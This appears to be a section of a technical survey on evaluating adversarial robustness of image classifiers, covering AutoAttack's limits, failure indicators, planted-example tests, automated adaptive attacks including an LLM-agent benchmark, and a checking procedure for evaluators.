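Papers on new attacks often compare them with older ones that had fewer passes or worse settings. Cinà, Rony and colleagues (2025), in *AttackBench*, compared 102 implementations of 20 attacks and stopped each one after 2,000 passes per image. They plotted robust accuracy against the size of the budget and measured the area under the curve, which is smaller for a stronger attack. An attack's score is

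$$\frac{a\,\epsilon_0 - A}{a\,\epsilon_0 - A^*},$$

where $a$ is clean accuracy, $A$ is the attack's area, $A^*$ is the area for all attacks combined, and $\epsilon_0$ is the budget at which the combination breaks every image. An attack that always finds the smallest known perturbation scores 100%.

On CIFAR-10 under $\ell_\infty$, the targeted and untargeted forms of Auto-PGD were the top two attacks, at 97.6% and 97.5%. This supports Croce and Hein's choice of attack, but no attack in any category reached 100%, so combining attacks still helps.

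The implementation also mattered. Auto-PGD scored 97.5% with the original code and 77.5% with the version in the ART attack library. Cinà and colleagues found that ART's version restarts five times by default and so runs out of passes. On ImageNet, the original code scored 39.1%, while a third library's version, which uses DLR instead of cross-entropy, scored 97.0%. A paper that reports "Auto-PGD" without its loss, restarts and library omits details that can change the result.

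Researchers also shorten AutoAttack to save time. In tests by Melis and colleagues on adversarially trained networks, the two Auto-PGD attacks alone matched the full set under both $\ell_2$ and $\ell_\infty$, and random starting points and gradient averaging typically changed the result by no more than one image in 1,000. The largest saving in seconds under $\ell_\infty$ was on a vision transformer, where the two attacks took 1,392 seconds instead of 6,046. *Characterizing Model Robustness via Natural Input Gradients* (2024) reports that the longer "plus" version of AutoAttack raised attack success by only 0.08 points while using over five times the computation.

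Cutting the number of steps is riskier. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) leaves out FAB and runs 40 steps instead of 100, which gives scores about half a point above RobustBench's. Comparisons within that paper remain fair if every network's score is inflated by a similar amount. But half a point is about five times the full AutoAttack's typical error, so a table should not mix scores from the shortened and full attacks.

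### Classifiers that combine several networks

The largest gap in the first table is for the classifier by Bai and colleagues, which mixes the outputs of an accurate ordinary network and an adversarially trained one. It is deterministic and reaches 95.23% clean accuracy, but its accuracy under the 17 attacks combined was 0.99 points lower than under AutoAttack. On the other nine networks that Xie and colleagues tested, the difference was 0.07 to 0.18 points.

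No single attack was close to sufficient on this classifier. PMA alone left 68.43% accuracy, 1.36 points more than all 17 attacks together, while on the other networks that gap was at most 0.28 points. The choice of loss also mattered more: PGD with cross-entropy left 5.5 points more accuracy than PGD with the probability margin, compared with 1.3 to 2.3 points on the other networks. On a mixed classifier for ImageNet, the difference was 8.4 points. This is probably partly because a single change to the image has to work against two very different networks, whose gradients may point in different directions.

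*MixedNUTS* (2024), which proposes another mixed classifier, therefore uses a version of AutoAttack strengthened for its own design. Yu and colleagues write that attack ensembles still significantly overestimate the robustness of ensemble defences, citing the 2022 paper that introduced the MORA attack. Their warning applies less to one of the three defences they cite, the voting networks by Pang and colleagues, because AutoAttack had already reduced those networks' accuracy to zero at a budget of 0.02.

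### Effects on the rankings

Pan and colleagues' scores cover 50 networks on three datasets. Ranking the networks by the new attack instead of AutoAttack swaps only three adjacent pairs, and two of the swaps involve mixed classifiers by Bai and colleagues. On CIFAR-10, their classifier drops from sixth to seventh. The third pair was only 0.03 points apart under AutoAttack.

Larger reversals occur, as with the MeanSparse entries on the CIFAR leaderboards. On ImageNet, a network by Wong, Rice and Kolter scored 0.92 points higher than one by Salman and colleagues under AutoAttack. Under AutoAE, it scored 0.20 points lower on the same 5,000 images and 0.26 points lower on all 50,000.

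For ordinary adversarially trained networks, the choice of test images adds more uncertainty than the attack does. With 10,000 images and a robust accuracy near 70%, the standard error is about 0.46 points, several times AutoAttack's usual overstatement. Testing two networks on the same images makes the comparison somewhat more precise, but a lead of a tenth of a point is still weak evidence that one is more robust. The top CIFAR-10 network scores 14 points higher than the best network in the 2020 test, a gap more than a hundred times the usual overstatement.

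## Which warning signs catch which failures

The six cases differ in which assumption failed, whether the score was too high or too low, and by how much. The figures are for CIFAR-10 with a perturbation budget of 8/255 unless the table gives another.

| Case | What failed | Error in the score | Size | What exposed it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dummy classes (DUCAT) | One output per class | Too high as published; too low if the raw outputs count | 29 points | An attack on both outputs of the true pair |
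| Detectors | The system always answers | Too low for the classifier alone; too high if the detector runs afterwards | Unknown for AutoAttack; joint attacks raised success on four detectors from at most 13% to at least 83% at a budget of 0.01 | An attack on classifier and detector together |
| Diffusion purification (DiffPure) | The same image always gets the same logits | Too high | Over 20 points for one submission, about 40 or more for ten | Better gradients and repeated runs |
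| Changed labels | The original label stays correct | Too low if people see the new class too; too high if the network keeps an outdated answer | At most 6 points too low; unknown in the other direction | Human raters |
| Denoising front end | Nothing in the criterion; the gradients mislead | Too high | 26 points for a single network, 73 for a random choice of three | An attack that ignores the front end |
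| Ordinary adversarial training | Nothing in the criterion; the search misses a few images | Too high | About 0.1 points | Stronger searches |

### A wrong criterion and an incomplete search

For a deterministic system, AutoAttack can go wrong on an image in two ways. It can miss a real error, or it can count a success that causes no error. With both measured as shares of the test images,

$$\text{score} - \text{true robust accuracy} = \text{missed errors} - \text{false successes}.$$

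If the criterion matches the system's decision rule, there are no false successes. The score is then an upper bound on the true robust accuracy, and a longer search can only bring it closer to that value. This is the case for the adversarially trained networks.

With the wrong success criterion, the score no longer bounds robust accuracy. Suppose a system is robust on 500 of 1,000 images, and AutoAttack misses real errors on 80 others but counts 30 false successes. The score is 55%. A longer search might cut the missed errors to 20 and raise the false successes to 60, giving 46%. That score understates the system's true robustness of 50%, even though it looks like the result of a better attack.

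Running the full system on AutoAttack's results removes the false successes but can cause real errors to be missed, as probably happened with DUCAT. More iterations would not have corrected DUCAT's score, because AutoAttack had already stopped attacking the affected images.

More iterations help when the criterion is right and the search is too short, as with Square Attack on the k-winners-take-all network. They help much less when every step follows a misleading gradient, as on the denoising front end. For DiffPure, a single check is a poor criterion because the system is random, and inaccurate gradients also weaken the search.

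### AutoAttack's automatic warnings

Croce and Hein added automatic checks to the AutoAttack code in September 2021, according to the project notes on Ecosyste.ms. The checks print a message but do not change the score.

| Warning | Trigger | Advice |
|---|---|---|
| Randomness | Repeated runs on the same images give different outputs | Use the rand version |
| Probabilities | Each image's outputs lie between 0 and 1 and add up to 1 | Return logits instead |
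| Zero gradients | The gradient at Auto-PGD's starting point is exactly zero for at least one image | Treat gradient attacks as unreliable |
| Square Attack | Square Attack lowers robust accuracy by more than 0.2 points after the gradient attacks | Give it more queries and restarts, or design an adaptive attack |
| Optimisation at inference | The model computes gradients while it classifies an image | Treat AutoAttack as possibly insufficient |

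The warning about probabilities addresses the common mistake of applying cross-entropy loss to a model that already ends in a softmax. The loss then applies a second softmax. If a ten-class model gives one class a probability close to 1, the second softmax reduces it to about 23%, so the loss does not look saturated. But the gradient is still close to zero because it has to pass through the first softmax.

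None of the five warnings concerns extra classes. The code counts the outputs only to make sure there are enough for the DLR loss and the chosen number of targets. DUCAT's 20 outputs for ten classes therefore trigger no warning, and neither does an extra output for refusals. Comparing the number of outputs with the number of labels would catch both, but it would also flag some harmless networks, such as those trained with DuRM. Wang and colleagues describe DuRM as an earlier method that typically adds one or two dummy classes, to which no image is expected to be assigned.

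A separate detector also triggers no warning, because AutoAttack never queries it. Changed labels don't trigger one either, because they don't show up in the model's outputs. Most adversarially trained networks trigger no warnings, which is reasonable for an error of a tenth of a point.

DiffPure triggers the randomness warning, but the recommended rand version still overstated its robustness by at least 13 points in Liu and colleagues' tests. The denoising front end triggers the Square Attack warning when it uses a single network, and the advice to design an adaptive attack is correct. When it chooses randomly among three networks, it triggers the randomness warning instead. Switching to the rand version then makes the evaluation less reliable, because that version omits Square Attack. Following this advice would have overstated the robustness of one of the ensembles that Boytsov and colleagues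 built by more than 70 points.

Pintor, Demetrio and colleagues (2021), in *Indicators of Attack Failure*, similarly criticize the Square Attack warning because it works only if a black-box search succeeds, and such searches are harder and need more computation than gradient attacks.

### Defences that optimise at test time

The strongest evidence for the warning about optimisation came a few months later, when Croce, Gowal and colleagues (2022) attacked nine defences that adjust the image or the network before each answer, in *Evaluating the Adversarial Robustness of Adaptive Test-time Defenses*. Some of these defences take one gradient step and others as many as 40. The adjustment loop can contain operations without a gradient, or so many steps that the gradient vanishes or explodes. The usual shortcut, treating the loop as if it returned its input unchanged, also becomes less accurate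 with more steps.

The table gives robust accuracy in per cent on CIFAR-10. "Static" is the underlying classifier without the test-time step, and the last column compares the time needed to classify an image.

| Defence | Reported | Re-evaluated | Static | Time compared with static |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kang and colleagues (SODEF) | 57.76 | 52.2 | 53.9 | 2× |
| Chen and colleagues, at 2/255 | 34.5 | 5.6 | 0.0 | 59× |
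| Wu and colleagues | 65.70 | 61.0 | 63.0 | 46× |
| Alfarra and colleagues | 79.2 | 66.6 | 66.6 | 8× |
| Shi and colleagues | 51.02 | 3.7 | 0.0 | 518× |
| Qian and colleagues | 65.07 | 12.6 | 7.7 | 4× |
| Hwang and colleagues | 52.65 | 43.8 | 49.3 | 40× |
| Mao and colleagues | 63.83 | 58.4 | 59.4 | 407× |
| Yoon and colleagues | 69.71 | 33.7 | 0.0 | 176× |

All nine papers overestimated robustness, by a median of 12.6 points. Four defences made their static classifier less robust, and one made no difference. The defence by Yoon and colleagues added 33.7 points to an undefended classifier, but an ordinary adversarially trained network does better with a tiny fraction of the computation.

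The warning may miss some defences of this kind, because the check cannot detect a loop that computes no gradients. Only five of the nine use gradient descent at test time. SODEF, for instance, runs a numerical solver instead.

SODEF also shows how AutoAttack's output can mislead when an evaluator reuses it. The original paper ran AutoAttack on the static classifier and tested SODEF on the resulting images. AutoAttack returns the original image whenever it finds no error, so most of those images were unaltered. It also doesn't strengthen an error after finding one. When Croce and colleagues repeated this transfer on 1,000 images, SODEF scored 60.9%, seven points above the static classifier. They then used the highest-loss image Auto-PGD found for each test image, and SODEF scored 52.2%.

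### Six indicators of a failed attack

Pintor and colleagues look for signs of failure in the attack itself, such as the path it takes through the space of images. They define six indicators and a repair for each:

| Indicator | When it fires | Repair |
|---|---|---|
| Unavailable gradients | The gradient is zero or the software cannot compute it | Use BPDA |
| Unstable predictions | The loss changes by at least 10% on average at 100 random points very close to the image | Average gradients |
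| Silent success | The attack passes through an adversarial example but returns a point that is not one | Return the best point |
| Incomplete optimisation | At least 1% of the total improvement in the loss came in the last ten iterations | Change the step size or add iterations |
| Transfer failure | The result fools the model used in the search but not the full defence | Include the whole defence in the search |
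| Unconstrained attack failure | The attack fails even with no limit on the change | Change the loss |

The last indicator is the same kind of check that gave away the denoising front end at very large budgets.

Pintor and colleagues found silent success in four popular libraries (Foolbox, CleverHans, ART and Torchattacks), whose PGD attacks returned the last point of the search even if an earlier one had fooled the model. They list AutoAttack under the same fault because it returns the original image when it fails, the behaviour that misled SODEF's evaluation.

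They tested the indicators on seven defences, with 100 images each. The table gives robust accuracy in per cent. "Auto-PGD" is the better of the cross-entropy and DLR versions, and the last column lists the indicators that fired during the original attack.

| Defence | Original attack | Auto-PGD | Repaired attack | Indicators |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defensive distillation | 95 | 0 | 1 | Unavailable gradients, unconstrained failure |
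| k-winners-take-all | 67 | 28 | 9 | Unstable predictions, silent success, incomplete optimisation, unconstrained failure |
| Random input transformations | 32 | 12 | 0 | Unstable predictions, silent success, incomplete optimisation |
| Voting networks | 48 | 0 | 0 | Incomplete optimisation, unconstrained failure |
| One detector from a larger set | 77 | 3 | 1 | Incomplete optimisation, unconstrained failure |
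| JPEG compression | 74 | 51 | 1 | Unavailable gradients, transfer failure |
| Deep Neural Rejection | 75 | 2 | 3 | Incomplete optimisation, unconstrained failure |

At least two indicators fired for each of the seven defences. None fired for the two controls, an ordinary network and an adversarially trained one, but two controls are too few to estimate the false alarm rate. The defences also came from a list of mostly known failures, so the test shows that the indicators detect familiar mistakes.

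The indicators can also show that a repaired attack is still too weak. The repaired attack on k-winners-take-all reduced accuracy to 9%, but the signs of incomplete optimisation and unconstrained failure remained. The hand-made attack from 2020 had already reduced accuracy much further on a different network with the same defence.

Deep Neural Rejection gives its network an extra class for suspicious images, much like a dummy class. The original attack sometimes got stuck in that class, and a loss that steers the search away from it fixed the problem. Auto-PGD with the DLR loss left the network with 20% accuracy, because the network's scores were often nearly equal, which made the denominator of the loss extremely small.

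Some of the repairs need a person because, according to Pintor and colleagues, choosing a new loss or building a model that includes the whole defence is hard to automate. The absence of warnings doesn't prove that a model is robust, because the indicators cover only known kinds of failure.

*AUTO-ART* (Talluri, 2026) describes a newer tool that screens models for masked gradients before running computationally intensive attacks. The paper reports that 92% of the configurations the tool flagged did have masked gradients. The other 8% were false alarms, but these figures don't measure how many masked models the tool missed.

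### Planting an adversarial example

An attack that finds nothing may be weak, or there may be nothing to find. Zimmermann, Brendel and colleagues (2022), in *Increasing Confidence in Adversarial Robustness Evaluations*, remove that ambiguity by changing the network so that an adversarial example certainly exists. For each test image, their test works as follows:

1. Keep the whole network except its last layer.
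2. Collect random points well inside the budget, including the original image, and other random points exactly at its edge.
3. Train a new last layer with two classes, "inside" and "edge". If it cannot separate the two groups perfectly, skip the image.
4. Run the original attack on the new network, starting from the original image.

Every edge point is within the budget and has a different class from the original image, so each one is an adversarial example. To pass the test, an attack should find one for at least 95% of the images. The evaluator also tries about as many random points as the attack had queries. If random guessing succeeds nearly as often as the attack, the test is too easy. Zimmermann and colleagues recommend starting with the hardest version of the test and making it easier until the attack succeeds almost every time, then comparing its success rate with that of random guessing.

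A detector needs two versions of the test. The regular version plants examples that the detector accepts. An attack that ignores the detector could still pass this version, because the detector may rarely reject anything in the new task. The inverted version therefore plants examples that the detector rejects, and the attack must find those. Only an attack that takes the detector into account should pass both.

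The original evaluations of 11 out of 13 published defences failed the test. Other researchers had already broken nine of these 11, and Zimmermann and colleagues then broke the remaining two:

- **A training method by Sarkar and colleagues.** The original attack found a planted example for only 4% of images. The evaluation code had left part of the network in training mode, so the model changed during the attack. With that fixed and 75 steps instead of 20, the attack passed the test perfectly and robust accuracy fell from 60.15% to at most 1%.
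- **A detector by Yang and colleagues.** The original attack ignored the detector and scored 26% on the regular test and 63% on the inverted one. A joint attack scored 99% and cut robust accuracy from 99% to below 12%.

Two flawed evaluations passed the test. In one, the test was too easy, because random guessing succeeded on more than 75% of the images. In the other, by Sen and colleagues, the attack worked, but the evaluators had set it to move away from the network's predicted class instead of the true one, so it could correct the mistake on an image the network already got wrong. The test cannot detect this error because its new network classifies every original image correctly.

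The test could also miss failures caused by dummy classes, for a related reason. Dummy classes sit in the last layer, which the test replaces, so an attack that drifts into them could pass easily. To prevent this, the evaluator would have to give the new layer two classes with a dummy for each. Zimmermann and colleagues made comparable changes for an ensemble and for a network that classifies by distance to fixed targets.

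The next table compares the three sets of checks on the six cases. Most entries are predictions from how each check works.

| Case | AutoAttack's warnings | Pintor and colleagues' indicators | Planted example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dummy classes | None | Transfer failure, if the full system classifies the results | Missed unless the new layer has dummies |
| Detector | None | Transfer failure | Caught by the regular and inverted tests together |
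| DiffPure | Randomness | Unstable predictions | Hard to apply, since purification blurs the two groups |
| Changed labels | None | None | None |
| Front end, one network | Square Attack | Probably unconstrained failure | Probably caught |
| Front end, random choice of three | Randomness | Probably unstable predictions | Probably caught, if the new layer can separate the groups |
| Adversarial training | Usually none | None | None |

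Transfer failure is the most useful indicator of a wrong criterion because it compares the attack's success on the inner model with the full system's final answer. The evaluator can use it only after noticing that the inner model and the full system differ.

### Attempts to automate adaptive attacks

These checks tell an evaluator that an attack is weak, but someone still has to build a better one. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* concluded in 2020 that nobody could automate this work. A year later, Yao, Bielik and colleagues (2021), in *Automated Discovery of Adaptive Attacks on Adversarial Defenses*, automated part of it. Their tool, Adaptive AutoAttack or A³, assembles an attack from techniques that experts had used before:

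1. It tries removing each layer whose input and output have the same size, and tries replacing the gradients of individual layers with approximations. It keeps the version that a standard Auto-PGD attack exploits best.
2. It searches over attacks, settings and losses, testing many candidates on a few images and keeping the best quarter each time it doubles the number of images.
3. It adds the winning attack to a list, removes the images that attack has broken, and searches again for an attack on the rest.

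The simplified network only produces candidates, and every candidate has to fool the original model. On ten of 24 defences, A³ found 3.0% to 50.8% more adversarial examples than AutoAttack's fixed ensemble, and it performed similarly or slightly better on the others. Pintor and colleagues note that these gains required much more computation.

The first step is close to what exposed the denoising front end, whose input and output are both images of the same size. A³ would try removing the front end if it treated it as a single layer. Dummy classes would be harder for A³ to handle, because none of the listed losses lowers both outputs of a pair. Yao and colleagues regard devising truly new attacks as creative work that such a search cannot do.

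AI agents can write new attack code instead of choosing from a list. *AutoAdvExBench* (Carlini, Rando and colleagues, 2025) tested this on 75 implementations of defences, 51 from the original research code or later reimplementations and 24 from a self-study course that had rewritten published defences to be easy to analyse. The agent receives the defence's code, a budget and 1,000 images, and has to return altered versions of the images. The benchmark counts a defence as broken if accuracy on those altered images is less than half the clean accuracy. This threshold is crude, as Mądry and colleagues' adversarially trained network, with about 87% clean accuracy and 44.04% under AutoAttack, is within a point of counting as broken.

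The agent works in four steps. These were the results on the 51 research implementations for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a model from the AI company Anthropic and the best on them in the March 2025 version of the study:

| Step | Defences completed |
|---|---|
| Run the defence on an image | 31 |
| Make it differentiable | 22 |
| Carry out a single-step attack | 13 |
| Carry out a many-step attack | 11 |

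Most of the agents' failures came before any real attack began. No model broke any of the 16 defences written for an old version of TensorFlow, because the agents kept calling functions that version lacked. In another case, a step had no gradient, so the agent invented one that summed the pixels. When gradients existed but pointed the wrong way, the agent never found the right fix, although evaluators most need help with that failure.

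The scores rose quickly. In March, the best model broke 21% of the research implementations. The July 2025 conference version of *AutoAdvExBench* (Carlini, Debenedetti and colleagues, 2025) reports 30% for Claude Opus 4 and 37% for an ensemble of agents. On the course exercises, they scored 79% and 87%. Much stronger models have appeared since, so these scores are a poor guide to what agents can do now. Even so, the 2025 results show that software can write some successful adaptive attacks without an expert. In the March version, the cost was between $0.51 and $3.74 per defence.

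### A checking procedure

An evaluator can avoid most of the large errors in four steps.

1. **Write down the decision rule.** List every operation between the image and the final answer, including remapping, refusals, random noise and votes. State what counts as an error and how often the attacker may resubmit an image.

2. **Put the rule inside the attacked model.** For dummy classes, return the larger logit of each pair. For a detector with suspicion score $s$ and threshold $\tau$, the evaluator can replace the true class's logit with

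   $$z'_y = \max\Big(z_y,\; \max_{j \neq y} z_j + s - \tau\Big).$$

The margin then equals $\max(m, s - \tau)$, which tests for an accepted error. This function depends on the true label, so the evaluator has to run AutoAttack separately on the images of each class. The evaluator also has to count separately the unaltered images that the system rejects, because they count as robust under this margin.

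3. **Classify every returned image with the full system.** Measure its distance from the original as well. If the system is random, use fresh noise and as many runs as the attacker has attempts. For a deterministic system, any image that AutoAttack counted as broken but the system classifies correctly reveals a mismatch. Correct the attacked function and attack the image again, since the search on it may have ended too early.

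4. **Run an adaptive attack.** Use the warnings and indicators to find the part of the defence that hinders the search, then approximate it, bypass it or choose a loss that avoids it. Before trusting a failure, check that the attack can find a planted example and that it succeeds on every image when the budget is unlimited.
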